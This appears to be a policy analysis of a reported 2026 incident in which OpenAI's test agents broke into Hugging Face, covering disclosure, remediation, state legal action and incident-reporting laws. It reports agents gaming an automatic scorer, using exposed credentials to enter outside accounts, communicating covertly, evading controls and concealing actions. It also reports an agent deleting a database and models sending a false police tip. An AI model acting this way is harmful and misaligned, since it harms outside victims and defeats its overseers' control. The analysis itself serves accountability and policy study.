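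The first notice omitted many details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had called for a fuller account. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

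The 37-page report came out on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page review the same day, based partly on about 1,300 transcripts from the agents. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce the answers to their test, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This differed from OpenAI's July account, in which the models broke in to get the solutions.

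A notice written within days of an incident can warn people but may misidentify the cause. Reporting rules therefore need to require both an early warning and a later explanation, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does for security incidents.

OpenAI also described warnings that it had missed. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff looked into a related alert and advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, the company shut down a service that the agents had taken over and made some repairs, and it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not understand why the agents' messages mattered.

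OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets one rule that directly addresses these failures. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a better commitment than a promise to be more vigilant because an outsider could check whether staff follow it. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

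The account of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI's own investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The reviewers could explain what the agents did that week, but their assignment did not cover the decisions from May and June. OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents.

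### Who repaired the damage and who paid

No law or contract had settled beforehand how the two companies would share the work. They divided it roughly like this:

| Task | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Removed the agents from its systems | Stopped the tests, and later locked away the main model involved |
| Notify | Told users and law enforcement | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July; undertook to notify owners of other services |
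| Restore | Rebuilt affected machines and replaced credentials | Helped with the investigation |
| Compensate | Asked for $100 million of computing power | Had not clearly agreed by 31 July |
| Correct the cause | Closed the weaknesses the agents had used | Tightened isolation and monitoring, and reported flaws to a software supplier |

Hugging Face, the victim, did the most urgent repairs itself, before it knew whom to hold responsible. When its staff asked leading commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams wider access to its models. An arrangement made before the incident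 could have provided that access on the first day.

OpenAI's own investigation found that the agents had used exposed passwords or similar credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of affected services. Hugging Face could not have warned these owners, and some of them might otherwise never have learned of the intrusions.

Delangue wanted the $100 million in computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defences against attacks like this one, not to cover losses, and the company gave no figure for its own costs in its July notice. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, reported on 31 July that it was unclear whether OpenAI would provide it. Asked about going to court, Delangue replied "We don't want to" and added that a company of about 200 people did not necessarily have the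 legal resources. Most victims of AI agents will have fewer legal resources than Hugging Face.

OpenAI meanwhile spent heavily on finding and correcting the cause. It used 3 million hours of processor time to search its logs. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, consulted three experts and valued that processor time at between $4 million and $15 million, which may have come from OpenAI's existing research budget. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new safeguards would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by about 20 per cent on average. OpenAI denied that those safeguards were a direct reaction to this one incident. This spending reduces the risk to future victims, but Hugging Face must bear its own losses unless OpenAI chooses to compensate it or a court orders OpenAI to do so.

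### How published facts fed legal demands

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They said OpenAI may have broken state and federal law "based on facts already in the public record". They asked the company to preserve eleven kinds of records, to stop tests of this type until it could show they were under control, and to ensure that no employee suffered for reporting wrongdoing.

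The attorneys general drew much of their letter from the two companies' publications. Their description of the missing safeguards came from OpenAI's notice of 21 July. One of their eleven requests covers cases in which models "identified and used publicly exposed credentials", wording from an OpenAI update a week later. They also repeated the early explanation that the agents were trying to steal an answer key, which the August review later corrected.

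However, some of the most damaging material came from journalists. Reuters had reported that an agent left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of test data. So OpenAI could not have avoided the letter just by publishing less. The attorneys general also asked for records about any staff who were involved in these events or knew about them. This could worry engineers, and a blameless review depends on their candour.

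Alabama then announced a subpoena on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the state is investigating whether OpenAI's safety failures violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. OpenAI still published its technical report two days later.

California went furthest, with its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaing OpenAI and then suing it on 16 November. The suit alleges unfair business practices and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information, blog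 posts and redacted messages. OpenAI said it had notified affected organisations, published two detailed reports and engaged constructively with the investigation. It objected that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and the return of money to people and organisations that lost it, possibly including Hugging Face. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a small fraction of what OpenAI spent searching its logs. Courts can count violations in other ways, so the total could be much higher. The orders, legal fees and publicity probably matter more to a company of this size.

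### Two readings of the case

The case may lead AI companies to publish less. OpenAI admitted what its agents had done, and within two weeks 15 attorneys general were quoting the admission back to it. A former employee told Forlini that friends at the company had become tight-lipped about the incident. If California's allegations are correct, OpenAI was much less forthcoming when an investigator asked for details of incidents it had not publicised.

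Alternatively, one company's openness may have encouraged more disclosure. Anthropic audited its tests after OpenAI's admission and, on 30 July, disclosed three unrelated cases in which its agents had broken into outside systems. OpenAI kept publishing after the letter and the subpoena. A company may find it easier to admit a problem once a competitor has admitted the same one, because the public then treats it as a fault of the industry. Staying silent also becomes riskier once journalists are asking every lab whether it has had a similar incident.

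The dates slightly weaken the second reading. Anthropic disclosed its three cases four days before the attorneys general sent their letter, so that disclosure isn't evidence that companies stay willing to disclose incidents when they face legal demands. Its later disclosure about a false police tip is better evidence because it seems to have come after the letter.

This case alone cannot settle which reading is right, because OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident secret. In the earlier model of reporting, a company under fault liability is better off reporting once the chance of discovery passes 37.5 per cent. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and had the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so the real chance was probably far higher. OpenAI's decision is therefore weak evidence of what a company does when nobody else has noticed an incident.

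The 80 or so other incidents would be more informative. If OpenAI had published most of the serious ones before Bonta asked, the first reading would look too pessimistic. If it had published only those that a victim could trace, it may have feared lawsuits or thought the rest too trivial to mention. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and needed investors to trust it, which may have given it a reason to be open that Company Y would not have. Nobody can count the incidents that other companies found but did not disclose.

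### A deleted database and a false police tip

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of the company that had deployed it. A company that loses its database is likely to notice without a report. It mainly needs to restore the data, which depends on whether it kept a backup that the agent could not reach. A reporting duty would mostly help other companies that use the same agent.

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. Officers have no obvious way to tell that a tip came from an AI company's test, so they depended on Anthropic to say so. Public disclosure is only part of the repair. Someone also has to withdraw the tip with the police force that received it, preferably before anyone acts on it, and tell any real person accused in it.

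In each of the three incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, a different party could see the harm. The deployer saw the deleted database, an outsider saw the intrusion, and only the developer was well placed to recognise that the tip was false. A rule that relied on victims' claims would probably catch the deletion and the intrusion but miss the false tip.

### Who responds after harm

OpenAI's response was unusually full. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that volunteers and editors assemble mainly from news reports. Only 48 of the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 (5 per cent) had a recorded response, meaning an official public statement from a company or person allegedly responsible for the AI system. The editors began looking for responses in 2023, and the share among incidents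 added since then was 5.8 per cent.

A company counted as having responded if it acknowledged the incident directly, even if it did not explain the incident, fix anything or pay anybody. The share of incidents that led to a full repair could therefore be even smaller than the share that drew a response, although a company may also settle privately with a victim without making a statement.

Knowing who was responsible for an incident did not help much in getting a response. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, produced the greatest demand for a response and for new laws. The researchers also found tentative signs that organisations received more substantive responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a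 blog post.

The Hugging Face case fits that last pattern. The victim was a well-known company with its own security team and a chief executive who could appear on CNN. In Alice's case, Z might get a similar response from Company Y, but the people whose data leaked probably wouldn't even get a letter.

The database is a poor guide to how often companies respond, because it contains what journalists chose to cover and what contributors chose to submit. Richards and colleagues accept that this bias heavily affects the statistics, and draw most of their conclusions from comparing similar incidents. Those comparisons still give reason to doubt that a company will come forward once everyone knows it is responsible.

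### What the law requires companies to report

Three laws set deadlines for some AI companies to report incidents. The table gives the main terms of each.

| Law | Who must report | Applies from | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 15 days, or less for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by member states |
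| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider could have to report an incident before the act requires it to keep the records that would explain the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73, which covers incident reporting, already applies, but that a later package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. These include the duty to keep logs for six months. The postponed requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already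 have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 73 probably wouldn't apply to Alice's assistant, since booking gym classes is not a high-risk use. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The EU's code of practice for these models sets out the details. That duty could apply to the developer of Alice's model, but not to Company Y unless Y had also developed the model.

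California's law might not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident either. Under the law, a developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents evaded its controls, and some tried to conceal what they had done, but whether that met these conditions is debatable.

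None of the three laws offers a protection like the one for American pilots, who can avoid a penalty by promptly reporting a mistake. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a journalist or a victim cannot simply ask the state for a copy. But this exemption does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that sent it. The law therefore penalizes a company in OpenAI's position for failing to report an incident, but does not reduce the risk of reporting one.

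The laws also do little to get harm repaired. Article 73 requires a provider to investigate a serious incident and take corrective action, which addresses the cause of the harm. The California and New York laws require reports. None of the three laws gives Hugging Face or Z a right to payment. That right has to come from the liability rules and bills that lawmakers are debating separately.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force issued an instruction on 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure about the police tip, that is the only one of these official demands to combine reporting harm with repairing it. It does not single out high-risk systems or the largest models. But the warning that Stanciuc quotes gives no deadline and no test of adequate repair, and no statute sets either. Without such a test, OpenAI could argue that its help with the investigation and its new safeguards were enough,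 and Hugging Face could reply that it had to rebuild its own systems.
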